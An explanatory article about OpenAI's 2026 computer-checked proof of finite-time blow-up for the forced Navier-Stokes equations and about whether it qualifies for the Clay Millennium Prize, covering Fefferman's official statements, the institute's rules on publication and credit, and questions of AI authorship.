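# The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize and OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof

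## The proof, the prize and where the matter stands

On 8 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a computer has checked every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, the private foundation that offers $1 million for each problem, has awarded nothing for it so far. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the money.

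The theorem has a proof, but the prize has separate conditions, beginning with publication in a refereed journal. As far as the public record shows, no journal had published the proof by early December 2026. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, an online encyclopaedia entry that follows the institute's listings up to 23 November, cites only OpenAI's own web page for the proof.

### The institute and its seven problems

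The financier Landon T. Clay founded the institute in 1998 with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe. Two years later he set aside $7 million to encourage work on seven hard problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), a summary of an Estonian radio commentary. The institute announced the list in Paris on 24 May 2000. The table roughly describes each problem and gives its label on the institute's website on 23 November 2026, as MathWorld recorded it.

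| Problem | The question, roughly | Institute's label |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does the behaviour of an associated function at one point give the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational points it has? | Unsolved |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind? | Unsolved |
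| Navier-Stokes equations | Does a smooth three-dimensional flow always stay smooth? | Active |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Unsolved |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is the sphere the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point? | Solved |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2? | Active |
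| Yang-Mills existence and mass gap | Does a rigorous quantum version of Yang-Mills theory exist, with a lightest particle of positive mass? | Unsolved |

In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute said it offered money for these problems to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier, to stress the value of working on the deepest problems, and to recognise achievements "of historic magnitude". Only the last of these reasons concerns paying a winner. The other two concern what a problem does for people while it is still open, and the institute also described the problems as a way to "deepen our human understanding" of mathematics. This partly explains why a finished proof does not lead to immediate payment.

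### The equations and what it means for them to blow up

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid. They describe water or air as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. They relate the acceleration of each small parcel of fluid to the pressure around it, its friction with neighbouring parcels (viscosity), and any outside force. Engineers and scientists use the equations in aircraft design, weather forecasting and the study of blood flow.

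A blow-up, or singularity, occurs when the fluid's speed grows without bound within a finite time. Viscosity works against this because friction tends to even out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense. Whether those solutions stay smooth remained an open question for about ninety years.

No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid, or "break", in the words of Plus Magazine. The result will not affect aircraft or weather forecasts, at least not soon. Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, saw no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules and are never perfectly smooth at the smallest scales. It is surprising that a law as simple as Newton's permits such behaviour even in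 an idealised fluid.

OpenAI's proof constructs a specific flow, in which a smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand, whose core shrinks as it speeds up. The shrinking keeps the energy finite. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a core that doubles its speed gains no energy if its volume falls to a quarter.

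The difficulty was keeping the outside force smooth while the fluid's speed grew without limit, since an infinite force could easily produce such growth. OpenAI explained that the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity must become very large but cancel almost exactly, leaving only a smooth remainder for the outside force to supply. The institute's official description of the problem allows four alternative answers, labelled A to D. This flow establishes statement C, and OpenAI's proof also establishes D.

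### How OpenAI found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on every open problem on the list and a few others. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could work on their own, exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI split the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that Navier-Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to construct one that breaks down, so nobody had to guess in advance which was true.

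The Euler equations are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity, and OpenAI had included the easier problem of whether their solutions can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that solutions can blow up, even with no outside force. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others, including the group that eventually succeeded. During the run, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

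A group of roughly 10,000 agents running at once produced the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents launched. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of output for Navier-Stokes alone, and 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried.

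Daily Baltic described the effort as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, which probably overstates it. The 88 hours are counted from the start of the whole project, but OpenAI concentrated its agents on Navier-Stokes only after it had the Euler result. Daily Baltic also reported that several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as experts in the subject. That fits OpenAI's account, in which people chose the targets, wrote the prompts and moved ideas between groups, while the agents did the mathematics.

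OpenAI executives told reporters that the proof cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million. Daily Baltic reported at least $10 million, including electricity, but did not say who made the estimate, so Bubeck's figure is more trustworthy. By any of these estimates, the computing cost more than the prize is worth. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, and added that such costs tend to fall as the company becomes more efficient.

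On 8 September OpenAI released a written paper and the Lean version of the proof. Scientific American wrote that the check in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Quanta Magazine pointed out that with any proof of this kind, people still have to confirm that the statement in the Lean code is the one mathematicians meant to prove.

### The institute's response

The institute published its first statement on the proof three days later, in a text dated 11 September. It wrote that it shared mathematicians' excitement at the news that the problem "has apparently been settled", and hoped that study of the ideas behind the proof would bring "waves of new human understanding". It said briefly of the prize that the rules set out how it evaluates a result and assigns credit, that the process is "deliberately unhurried", and that updates would follow.

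The institute wrote "apparently" even though a computer had already checked the proof. It could hardly have used a firmer word, because its rules let it recognise a solution only after mathematicians have had years to examine it, and they had had three days. The statement also did not name OpenAI or anyone else as the solver, with good reason, since the institute still had to assign credit.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's position has changed little since. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, announced no award and maintained that the principles behind the rules "remain valid". Two days earlier, the institute had posted a link to a podcast interview in which its president, the mathematician Martin Bridson, discussed what recent advances in AI might mean for the prizes.

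A copy of the list of Millennium Prize Problems on the Clay Mathematics Institute's website, stored on 8 September, the day of OpenAI's release, has Navier-Stokes under "Unsolved" with the five other problems then open. By 23 November, according to MathWorld, the institute had relabelled Navier-Stokes "Active".

The "Active" label on Navier-Stokes most likely means that someone has announced a full solution and the institute has not yet decided anything. The word appears nowhere in the prize rules, so the label starts no waiting period and does not commit the institute to an evaluation. The institute also listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Active" within three days of 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of it. No journal could have refereed the proof in that time. Yang-Mills, for which OpenAI has announced a construction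 that covers only part of the question, remained "Unsolved". The institute seems to have stopped calling Navier-Stokes unsolved, which is a small acknowledgement of the proof, but it keeps "Solved" for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem for which it has awarded a prize.

### The rules and who applies them

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) governs the prize. It has eight numbered sections and replaces every earlier version. It is dated 28 June 2018, and the institute's board adopted it on 26 September of that year, according to the institute's web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*. On that page, the institute also warns that it accepts no direct submissions and will offer no guidance beyond the document.

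Section 3 gives the institute nearly all the power over the prize. Under section 3(a) the institute alone may award a prize, and it may interpret or modify the rules "in its sole discretion". Section 3(b) lets it consult its Scientific Advisory Board and outside experts, whose advice it need not follow. Section 3(c) makes its decisions final, including when to award a prize, to whom and on what conditions.

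Section 3(d) makes the institute's deliberations and the advice it receives confidential. Nobody may publish the records for fifty years unless the institute's Board of Directors and its Scientific Advisory Board both agree. Under the same section, people whose solutions the institute evaluates have no right to an explanation and will not get one. If the institute declines to award the Navier-Stokes prize, mathematicians may have to guess why. Anyone who wants to predict its decision has little to go on besides the wording of the rules and the single award it has made.

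The conditions for a prize stand in section 4. They concern a "Proposed Solution", the rules' term for a complete mathematical solution to a problem as its official description defines it. The institute may award a prize if and only if:

1. a Qualifying Outlet, meaning a publication whose refereeing and standing the institute accepts, has published the solution;
2. at least two years have passed since that publication;
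3. the solution has achieved general acceptance among the world's mathematicians, as judged by the institute;
4. the solution satisfactorily answers the questions in the problem's official description, again as judged by the institute.

OpenAI's proof has no journal publication on record, so it does not yet meet the first condition, and the two-year period has not begun. A release on a company's website does not start that period, even if a computer has thoroughly checked the proof. Meeting all four conditions would not entitle anyone to the money either. Under the rules, the institute "may" then award a prize, and section 8 lists "no Prize" among the possible outcomes.

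## What the official problem asks, and whether a forced blow-up answers it

Section 4(d) of the institute's rules requires a solution to satisfactorily answer the questions in the problem's official description. Mathematicians can check this condition without waiting for a journal, because both the description and OpenAI's theorem are public. The doubtful point is that OpenAI's fluid blows up while an outside force acts on it. One could object that the force causes the blow-up, and that the problem was really about fluids with no outside force.

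The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). In about five pages, it defines the equations, restricts the permitted flows and forces, lists the statements whose proof would solve the problem, and surveys what mathematicians already knew.

### The equations and their conditions

The fluid is incompressible and fills all of three-dimensional space. In vector notation, it obeys these equations:

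1. ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f
2. div u = 0
3. u(x, 0) = u°(x)

The unknowns are the velocity u(x, t) and the pressure p(x, t) at point x and time t. The given quantities are the initial velocity u°, the outside force f and the viscosity ν, which is a positive constant.

Equation 1 is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration: ∂u/∂t is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the change due to the parcel moving to places where the fluid has a different velocity. On the right, νΔu is friction (Δ adds up the second derivatives in the three directions of space), −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low, and f is the outside force. Equation 2 means that as much fluid flows into any small region as out of it. Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, in which the velocity is multiplied by its own spatial derivatives.

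Fefferman restricts the starting flow and the force. The starting flow must satisfy equation 2 and must be smooth, meaning that one can differentiate it any number of times. Together with all its derivatives, it must also die away at great distances faster than any power of the distance. In symbols, for every K there is a constant C such that

|∂ᵅu°(x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|)⁻ᴷ,

where ∂ᵅ stands for any combination of derivatives. The force must be smooth at every point and at every time from zero onwards, and it must die away in both space and time:

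|∂ᵅf(x, t)| ≤ C(1 + |x| + t)⁻ᴷ.

Fefferman's example of an outside force is gravity, although a constant gravitational pull throughout space would fail this test because it never fades.

Fefferman accepts a solution as "physically reasonable" only if u and p are smooth for all time and the kinetic energy is bounded, meaning that the integral of |u(x, t)|² over all of space never exceeds a fixed constant. To avoid problems at infinity, a solver may instead study a fluid that repeats in every unit cube. The starting flow and the force then repeat too, the force needs to die away only in time, not in space, and the solution must be smooth and repeat in the same way.

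Without the energy condition, a fluid that starts at rest with no outside force could stay at rest or start moving in countless ways. If the pressure falls steadily in one direction across all of space, the whole fluid can accelerate in unison. The functions u = g(t) and p = −g′(t)·x satisfy the equations for any smooth g that starts at zero. The energy condition excludes these moving solutions because an infinite fluid moving in unison has infinite energy. In the periodic version, the velocity g(t) repeats from cube to cube but the pressure does not, and an erratum to the description makes explicit that the pressure must repeat too.

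### Statements A to D

Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers" while keeping the heart of the problem. All four assume three dimensions and positive viscosity.

- Statement A (existence, all of space): with the force equal to zero, every permitted starting flow has a smooth solution with bounded energy for all time.
- Statement B (existence, periodic): with the force equal to zero, every smooth, incompressible, repeating starting flow has a smooth, repeating solution for all time.
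- Statement C (breakdown, all of space): for some permitted starting flow and some permitted force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.
- Statement D (breakdown, periodic): for some permitted repeating starting flow and some permitted repeating force, no smooth, repeating solution exists for all time.

A and B concern only unforced fluids, whereas C and D let the solver choose a force. The force can be zero, which meets the smoothness and decay conditions, so if A fails for some starting flow, that flow with zero force proves C. A and C therefore cannot both be false, but they could both be true, since unforced fluids might stay smooth forever even if some force can cause a breakdown. So a proof of C solves the official problem but leaves A undecided, and a proof of D likewise leaves B undecided.

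The asymmetry in Fefferman's statement makes both tasks easier. A proof of existence has to cover only zero force instead of every smooth force, while a proof of breakdown may use any smooth force instead of having to do without one. This is presumably the leeway he had in mind.

### OpenAI's theorem beside statement C

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* concerns a flow that is smooth from time 0 up to, but not including, time 1. The table compares the theorem with what statement C requires.

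| Statement C | OpenAI's theorem |
|---|---|
| A positive viscosity | Every positive viscosity |
| A smooth, incompressible starting flow that dies away at great distances | A fluid at rest, u° = 0 |
| A smooth force that dies away in space and time | A smooth force that is zero outside a bounded region and a bounded stretch of time |
| No smooth solution with bounded energy for all time | A flow with bounded energy whose speed grows without limit as t approaches 1, which excludes any such solution |

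A fluid at rest trivially meets the problem's conditions on the starting flow, and a force that is zero beyond some distance and after some time decays faster than any power of distance or time, as the problem requires. Fefferman's wording, "Take ν > 0", could mean one viscosity or all of them. OpenAI's theorem covers both readings, because multiplying all lengths and speeds by √ν turns a flow with viscosity 1 into one with viscosity ν.

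The energy stays bounded because the vortex core shrinks as the speed grows, and OpenAI's paper gives the rates. If τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), while the speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The core's energy, roughly its volume times the square of the speed, is then of order τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about ten times narrower and slightly more than ten times faster, and its energy falls to slightly more than a tenth of its earlier value.

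OpenAI's construction starts from a chosen flow and defines the force as whatever makes that flow satisfy equation 1. Without a correction, this force would become infinite in a ring around the core, where the vortex joins the slower fluid outside. The construction therefore adds brief, rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. The pulses' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the pulses still transport momentum on average, and this cancels the main part of the force that would become infinite. Further corrections remove the rest of it, so the remaining force and all its derivatives stay finite through the moment of blow-up.

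Lei and Ren (2026), mathematicians outside OpenAI, went through this argument in detail and wrote a two-paper account to make OpenAI's proof readable. They claim no original mathematics. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* completes the account and reaches the same result, unbounded speed under a smooth force.

The speed becomes infinite only at the origin, at time 1. According to *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), a study of singularities of this kind, the velocity and all its derivatives approach finite limits everywhere else. This is consistent with an older theorem of Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg, which implies that the singular points of a flow of this type cannot fill even a curve in space and time.

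Statement D follows with little extra work, because OpenAI's flow stays within a bounded region. The equations keep their form if one shrinks a flow in space and speeds it up to match. One can therefore fit the whole flow inside a unit cube and repeat it in every cube of a grid. Velocity and pressure are zero near the cube walls, so the copies do not disturb each other.

### Why no other solution can escape

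Statement C is the claim that no smooth solution exists, and it does not mention infinite speed. OpenAI constructed one flow that breaks down at time 1. This would not prove Statement C if a second flow, with the same start and the same force, could continue smoothly past that time. A standard comparison of energies shows that it could not.

Suppose that v is such a flow, smooth for all time and with bounded energy, and let P be its pressure. Let w = v − u be its difference from OpenAI's flow u. Both flows satisfy equation 1 with the same force, so the force drops out on subtraction:

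∂w/∂t + (v·∇)w + (w·∇)u = νΔw − ∇(P − p).

Now multiply by w and integrate over all of space. The pressure term and the term (v·∇)w contribute nothing, because both fluids are incompressible. Friction can only reduce the total. What remains is

d/dt ∫|w|² ≤ 2M ∫|w|²,

where M is the greatest steepness of u (the largest size of its spatial derivatives) up to the time in question. At any time before 1, OpenAI's flow is still smooth and lies within a bounded region, so M is finite. Both flows start from rest, which makes ∫|w|² zero at the start. A quantity that starts at zero and grows at most in proportion to itself stays at zero, so v and u agree at every time before 1.

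That is impossible, because a flow that is smooth for all time has a finite top speed in any bounded region from time 0 through time 1. OpenAI's flow reaches arbitrarily high speeds in such a region as time approaches 1. So v does not exist, and statement C holds.

Fefferman's energy condition matters in this argument too. The flow v need not vanish far away as u does, but the bound on its energy controls the contributions from infinity. Without such a bound, the existence of one flow would not rule out others, as the example of the fluid accelerating in unison shows.

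### The unforced question and its answer in November

OpenAI's proof of C gives no information about A. Its fluid starts from rest, and without a force it would stay at rest and never form a singularity. The force in the proof acts right up to the singularity, because each of the ever finer pulses needs a small push to start. Had the force been switched off just before the singularity and the flow still blown up, the flow at that moment would have been a smooth starting flow that blows up without force, and A would have been false.

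Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) examined how common such forces are in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*. They took an arbitrary smooth flow, smoothly cut a small pocket of still fluid into it, and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's flow in the pocket. The starting velocity stays the same and only the force changes, yet the new flow blows up by any chosen time. For a fluid that starts at rest, they found forces that cause blow-up arbitrarily close to every smooth force, as long as the measure of closeness gives little weight to fine, rapid variations (technically, fewer than half a derivative in space). This is no longer true with stricter measures. Forces that cause blow-up are therefore less unusual than they might seem, but the result doesn't address whether blow-up can happen without a force.

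On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved blow-up for the unforced Navier-Stokes equations in three dimensions. They relied heavily on AI, and their proof comes with a version in Lean.

Their method differs from OpenAI's. They first used a computer to find an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, in fixed steps. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Tao described this as one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. He found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to become a professionally written proof.

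Tao's post does not specify whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats periodically. In all of space, a blow-up from a permitted starting flow would disprove A and, with the force set to zero, prove C. In the periodic case, it would disprove B and, again with zero force, prove D. The question that OpenAI's proof left unanswered in September stayed open for about ten weeks.

### Which question specialists prefer, and which one the prize concerns

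There are good reasons to consider the unforced theorem deeper, because an unforced blow-up shows that the equations can break down without an external force. Statement C lets a solver tailor the force to the flow. OpenAI did this by defining the force as whatever its chosen flow needed to satisfy the equations. Nobody would expect to find this force in nature.

Leading specialists have put much of their effort into the unforced problem. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as a certain overall measure of its speed remains bounded. Terence Tao constructed a blow-up for a modified, "averaged" version of the equations, a step towards breakdown without a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster went on to prove the unforced theorem even though OpenAI had already released a proof of C, and Tao put the word "unforced" twice in the title of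 his post about it. All of this is compatible with the view that C is proved, since one can think the unforced theorem is more important and still accept that the institute asked for something less.

Specialists also ask other questions that go beyond the prize. The study of singularities like OpenAI's considers analytic forces, which meet a stricter requirement than smoothness. OpenAI's force does not qualify because it is zero in one region and active in another, which is impossible for an analytic force. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), an explanatory essay, emphasizes the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya's question of whether the equations determine a fluid's future uniquely, with or without singularities. Fefferman requires neither an analytic force nor an answer to Ladyzhenskaya's question.

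One remark in his text favours the unforced reading. In his survey of known results, he writes that either A and B hold or some smooth starting flow has a finite blow-up time, as if the problem were only about fluids without a force. But that remark summarises what is known, and he asks for a proof of one of the four statements. He set the force to zero in A and B and allowed one in C and D a few lines later, which can hardly be an oversight. Neither of the description's two errata changes what it permits as a force.

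Mathematicians were openly working with smooth forces before OpenAI's release. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post dated 7 September, Tao (2026) discussed forced blow-up in related equations. He included a result by Alpöge and Buckmaster that built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and placed this work within the general topic of the Navier-Stokes regularity problem.

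Quanta Magazine and Scientific American treated the Millennium problem as solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left open whether a blow-up under an applied force satisfies the institute's formulation, and said everything else depends on this question. The answer is in statements C and D, which expressly allow a force. The article also confused the results on the Euler equations. It applied OpenAI's phrase about "the unforced version" to the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster, but OpenAI was describing what its own agents had proved. The Alpöge and Buckmaster result that OpenAI acknowledged in September was the forced one.

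### How the rules treat a proof of statement C

The rules tie the prize to Fefferman's text. Section 5(a) limits eligibility to complete solutions of the problem as he states it, and Section 5(d) excludes any paper that does not address or refer to his specific questions, even if it deals with closely related ones. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper meets the requirement in 5(d) because it cites Fefferman and names alternatives C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* proves blow-up without any force, but it would not qualify because, as Fefferman notes, the Euler equation is not on the institute's list.

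Under section 5(b), the institute uses its standard procedure to evaluate "a resolution in either direction" of P versus NP or Navier-Stokes, so a proof of breakdown has the same standing as a proof of existence.

Section 5(c), on counterexamples, does not seem to apply to OpenAI's proof, because it begins with the words "In the case of the other Problems" and section 5(b) has just dealt with Navier-Stokes. Section 5(c) distinguishes counterexamples that effectively resolve a problem from those that leave it open once someone has reformulated it or removed a special case. For the second kind, the institute may recommend only a small award, paid from other funds. In September, OpenAI's proof might have seemed to fit that description rather well, since it settled the forced case and left the unforced problem open. But statement C is one of the four statements whose proof Fefferman requested,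 so a proof of it does not reveal a gap in the problem that anyone needs to repair.

Still, sections 4(d) and 5(a) make the institute the sole judge of whether a solution is satisfactory and complete, so nothing formally prevents it from finding a forced blow-up unsatisfactory.

The Clay Mathematics Institute is unlikely to reject OpenAI's proof for including a force, since it would have to disown two of the four statements it has published as acceptable answers. When the institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", OpenAI's forced proof was the only candidate, and the unforced proof was still more than two months away. The institute did not distinguish between fluids with and without a force in that statement or in its update of 4 December, two weeks after Tao's report on the unforced theorem.

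The institute has more reason to use its discretion on the written proof, which is about 166 pages long. It could ask whether the proof gives human readers every step, and whether the computer-checked theorem is the same as Fefferman's. In September, insisting on an unforced blow-up would have left the Millennium problem unsolved. Since the November result, it would instead turn attention from OpenAI's proof to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, so the institute's reading of the force now matters mainly for deciding who solved the problem.

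## Publication: what counts as a Qualifying Outlet

OpenAI's proof answers the official question, but the institute will not consider it for a prize until it has been published in a Qualifying Outlet, as defined in section 6 of the rules. Section 5(e) rules out submitting a proof directly to the institute. A famous problem with a million-dollar prize attracts many mistaken solutions, and the institute presumably wants editors and referees to weed them out first.

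### What an outlet needs

The ordinary route, in section 6(a)(i), is "a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute". The Clay Mathematics Institute does not define worldwide repute, but section 6(e) lists four features, and a publication that lacks any one of them does not qualify:

1. an editorial board with named members whom people can contact;
2. an editor or board member who knows the world's mathematicians well enough to find a suitable referee;
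3. a published refereeing process which, in the institute's opinion, ensures that experts in the field of the problem review and verify each paper;
4. a place on the list of publications that MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of mathematical literature, maintains.

The refereeing requirement is the most demanding. The institute wants experts to verify the paper as well as review it, although referees of long mathematics papers do not always check every line. These experts must specialize in the field of the problem, which for Navier-Stokes is the mathematics of fluid equations. A journal about proof-checking software might not meet this requirement if its referees know Lean but lack that expertise.

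A publication with all four features may still not qualify, since section 6(f) leaves the final decision to the institute's "sole and unfettered discretion". The institute keeps no list of acceptable journals and will not certify one in advance (section 6(c)), nor will it tell authors where or how to submit a paper (section 6(b)). This hardly matters for the most famous journals, but it is a real risk for authors who choose a new journal or an outlet with an unusual refereeing system. They might find out whether it qualified only when the institute took up their solution, at least two years after publication, and if it did not, they would have to start the process again.

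Section 6 does not require print, so an online journal can qualify.

### How OpenAI's release measures up

On 8 September OpenAI posted a PDF of its paper on its website and the Lean code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The table compares this release with the requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI's PDF and code |
|---|---|
| A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute | A technology company's website, with no referees |
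| A named editorial board that people can contact | None |
| An editor who can find suitable referees | None, although OpenAI employs mathematicians who would know whom to ask |
| A published process in which experts review and verify papers | None; a computer has verified the proof, but no referee has reviewed it for a journal |
| A place on MathSciNet's list | None; a company's website is not a journal or book series |

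The release has none of the required features, and lacking even one would disqualify it, so the two-year period did not begin on 8 September. The Lean check does not change this, because section 6(e) concerns the outlet, not the proof.

A journal also fixes a final text, whereas a company can change a paper on its website at any time. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), issued two days after the release, lists references 6 to 8 of OpenAI's paper as works by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. But one version of the paper has 16 references, none of them by these three, and its references 6 to 8 are a paper on the regularity of unforced flows, a treatise by Euler and Fefferman's official description. At least two versions have probably circulated under the same title. Anyone who cites the web address has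 no easy way to show which one they read.

### Where the paper stood in December

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that OpenAI had submitted the paper to a journal or that a journal had accepted it. OpenAI did not mention a journal when it announced the result. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), a paper on when flows stay smooth, still cited the proof as a preprint on OpenAI's website. OpenAI may still have submitted it, since journals normally keep papers under review confidential. OpenAI has less reason to hurry than most authors because it does not intend to claim the prize money.

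The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write a paper about its proof but would not accept Levent Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. There is no sign that Buckmaster accepted.

The closest thing to a journal version is the two-part account by Lei and Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) rewrites the construction of the collapsing vortex, and the second part, which followed in November, covers the pulses. Together they run to more than 280 pages, compared with about 166 for OpenAI's paper.

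Lei and Ren changed some of the argument. For the vortex core, they introduced a simpler linear model that explains why OpenAI's choices work. In the second part, their first set of pulses supplies all of the momentum transport missing from the vortex, whereas OpenAI's first set supplies only the main part. They also calculated the pressure only at the end of each round of corrections, dropping OpenAI's intermediate calculations. Changes like these require a close understanding of the proof, so the two papers are good evidence that specialists can follow it. Both papers are still unrefereed preprints.

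If a journal published both parts, the two-year period might begin even though Lei and Ren did not find the proof. The rules require a Qualifying Outlet to have published the Proposed Solution, but they do not specify who must write it up. One objection to this interpretation is that Section 6(d) mentions "the author of a Proposed Solution", which suggests that the institute expected the author and the solver to be the same. The institute could also ask whether a modified proof is still the same solution.

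Publication would also be difficult in practice, because research journals usually publish new results and Lei and Ren claim none. An editor might make an exception for a theorem of this importance, especially if no other refereed proof existed. The journal would have to accept both parts, because the second assumes the properties of the vortex that the first establishes.

### A paper with no named author

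OpenAI's own paper has a different problem, which is that its by-line lists only "OpenAI" and names no person. According to the European Mathematical Society, the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The society welcomed the result but said questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved".

Mathematicians began working on these questions before the proof appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 other members of a working group wrote it over the following eight months and released it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the association of national mathematical societies, has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

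The working group wrote that credit and responsibility for authorship belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Mathematicians who publish work produced with AI are alone responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations. They should also say which tools they used in a separate section of the paper.

The declaration does not bind any journal. Many journals and publishers already had guidelines on disclosing AI use, as the working group acknowledged, but policy on authorship was less settled. According to Universiteit Leiden's (2026) summary, the declaration urges journals and research organisations to develop clear policies on authorship, transparency and peer review. Editors who received OpenAI's paper today might therefore have to decide some of these matters themselves.

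A company is not an AI system, so a ban on AI authors would not directly exclude a paper signed "OpenAI". But no person has taken responsibility for the paper by name, so a reader who finds a gap in the written argument or a missing reference cannot tell from the by-line who should answer.

The obvious remedy is for some of OpenAI's mathematicians to sign the paper. Some mathematicians would object to people signing a proof that AI agents found, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* does not clearly forbid it. It requires human authors to disclose their tools and take responsibility for the result, but does not require them to have thought of every step.

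With a Lean version available, a person can fairly safely vouch that the theorem is correct. The references are harder to vouch for, because Lean does not check whether a paper credits the people whose ideas it uses, and a model trained on a vast amount of mathematics may reproduce an idea without its source. For such cases, the working group asks authors to search for the sources behind a result and to disclose where they cannot attribute it properly.

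OpenAI's proof does better on some of the group's other concerns. The group criticised companies for announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often with no research paper, but OpenAI released a full paper immediately. The group also suggested that societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated work, and formal verification where appropriate. OpenAI's paper opens with more than 20 pages of physical description and proof outline, although the by-line does not show whether people or agents wrote them. In Universiteit Leiden's summary, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg warned that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and could clutter the literature with false results. Editors therefore have good reason to be wary of AI papers in general, but this concern is a weak reason to reject a theorem that a computer has checked.

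These obstacles come from the journals. Section 6 does not require a named human author, so the paper would apparently meet the publication condition if a suitable journal accepted it with its current byline.

### Whether the code counts

Under Section 6(d), the institute "will not consider supplementary material submitted by the author of a Proposed Solution". This would matter little for most papers, but it could cause a separate problem for OpenAI's, because the strongest evidence for its theorem is a collection of code outside the paper.

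The collection, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains the Lean proofs of statements C and D and of OpenAI's Euler result. Anyone can download it and run the check. It includes instructions for checking the proofs independently with a tool called Comparator.

What section 6(d) excludes depends on how the words "submitted by the author" are read. On a narrow reading, they cover only what an author sends to the institute, such as a letter that fills a gap or a file of extra calculations. The code is already public, so the institute's experts could download it without OpenAI submitting anything. On a broad reading, the institute should judge only the published article and ignore everything the author has put elsewhere. The narrow reading fits the wording better. It also fits the ban on direct submissions, since both provisions would then stop authors from arguing their case to the institute in private.

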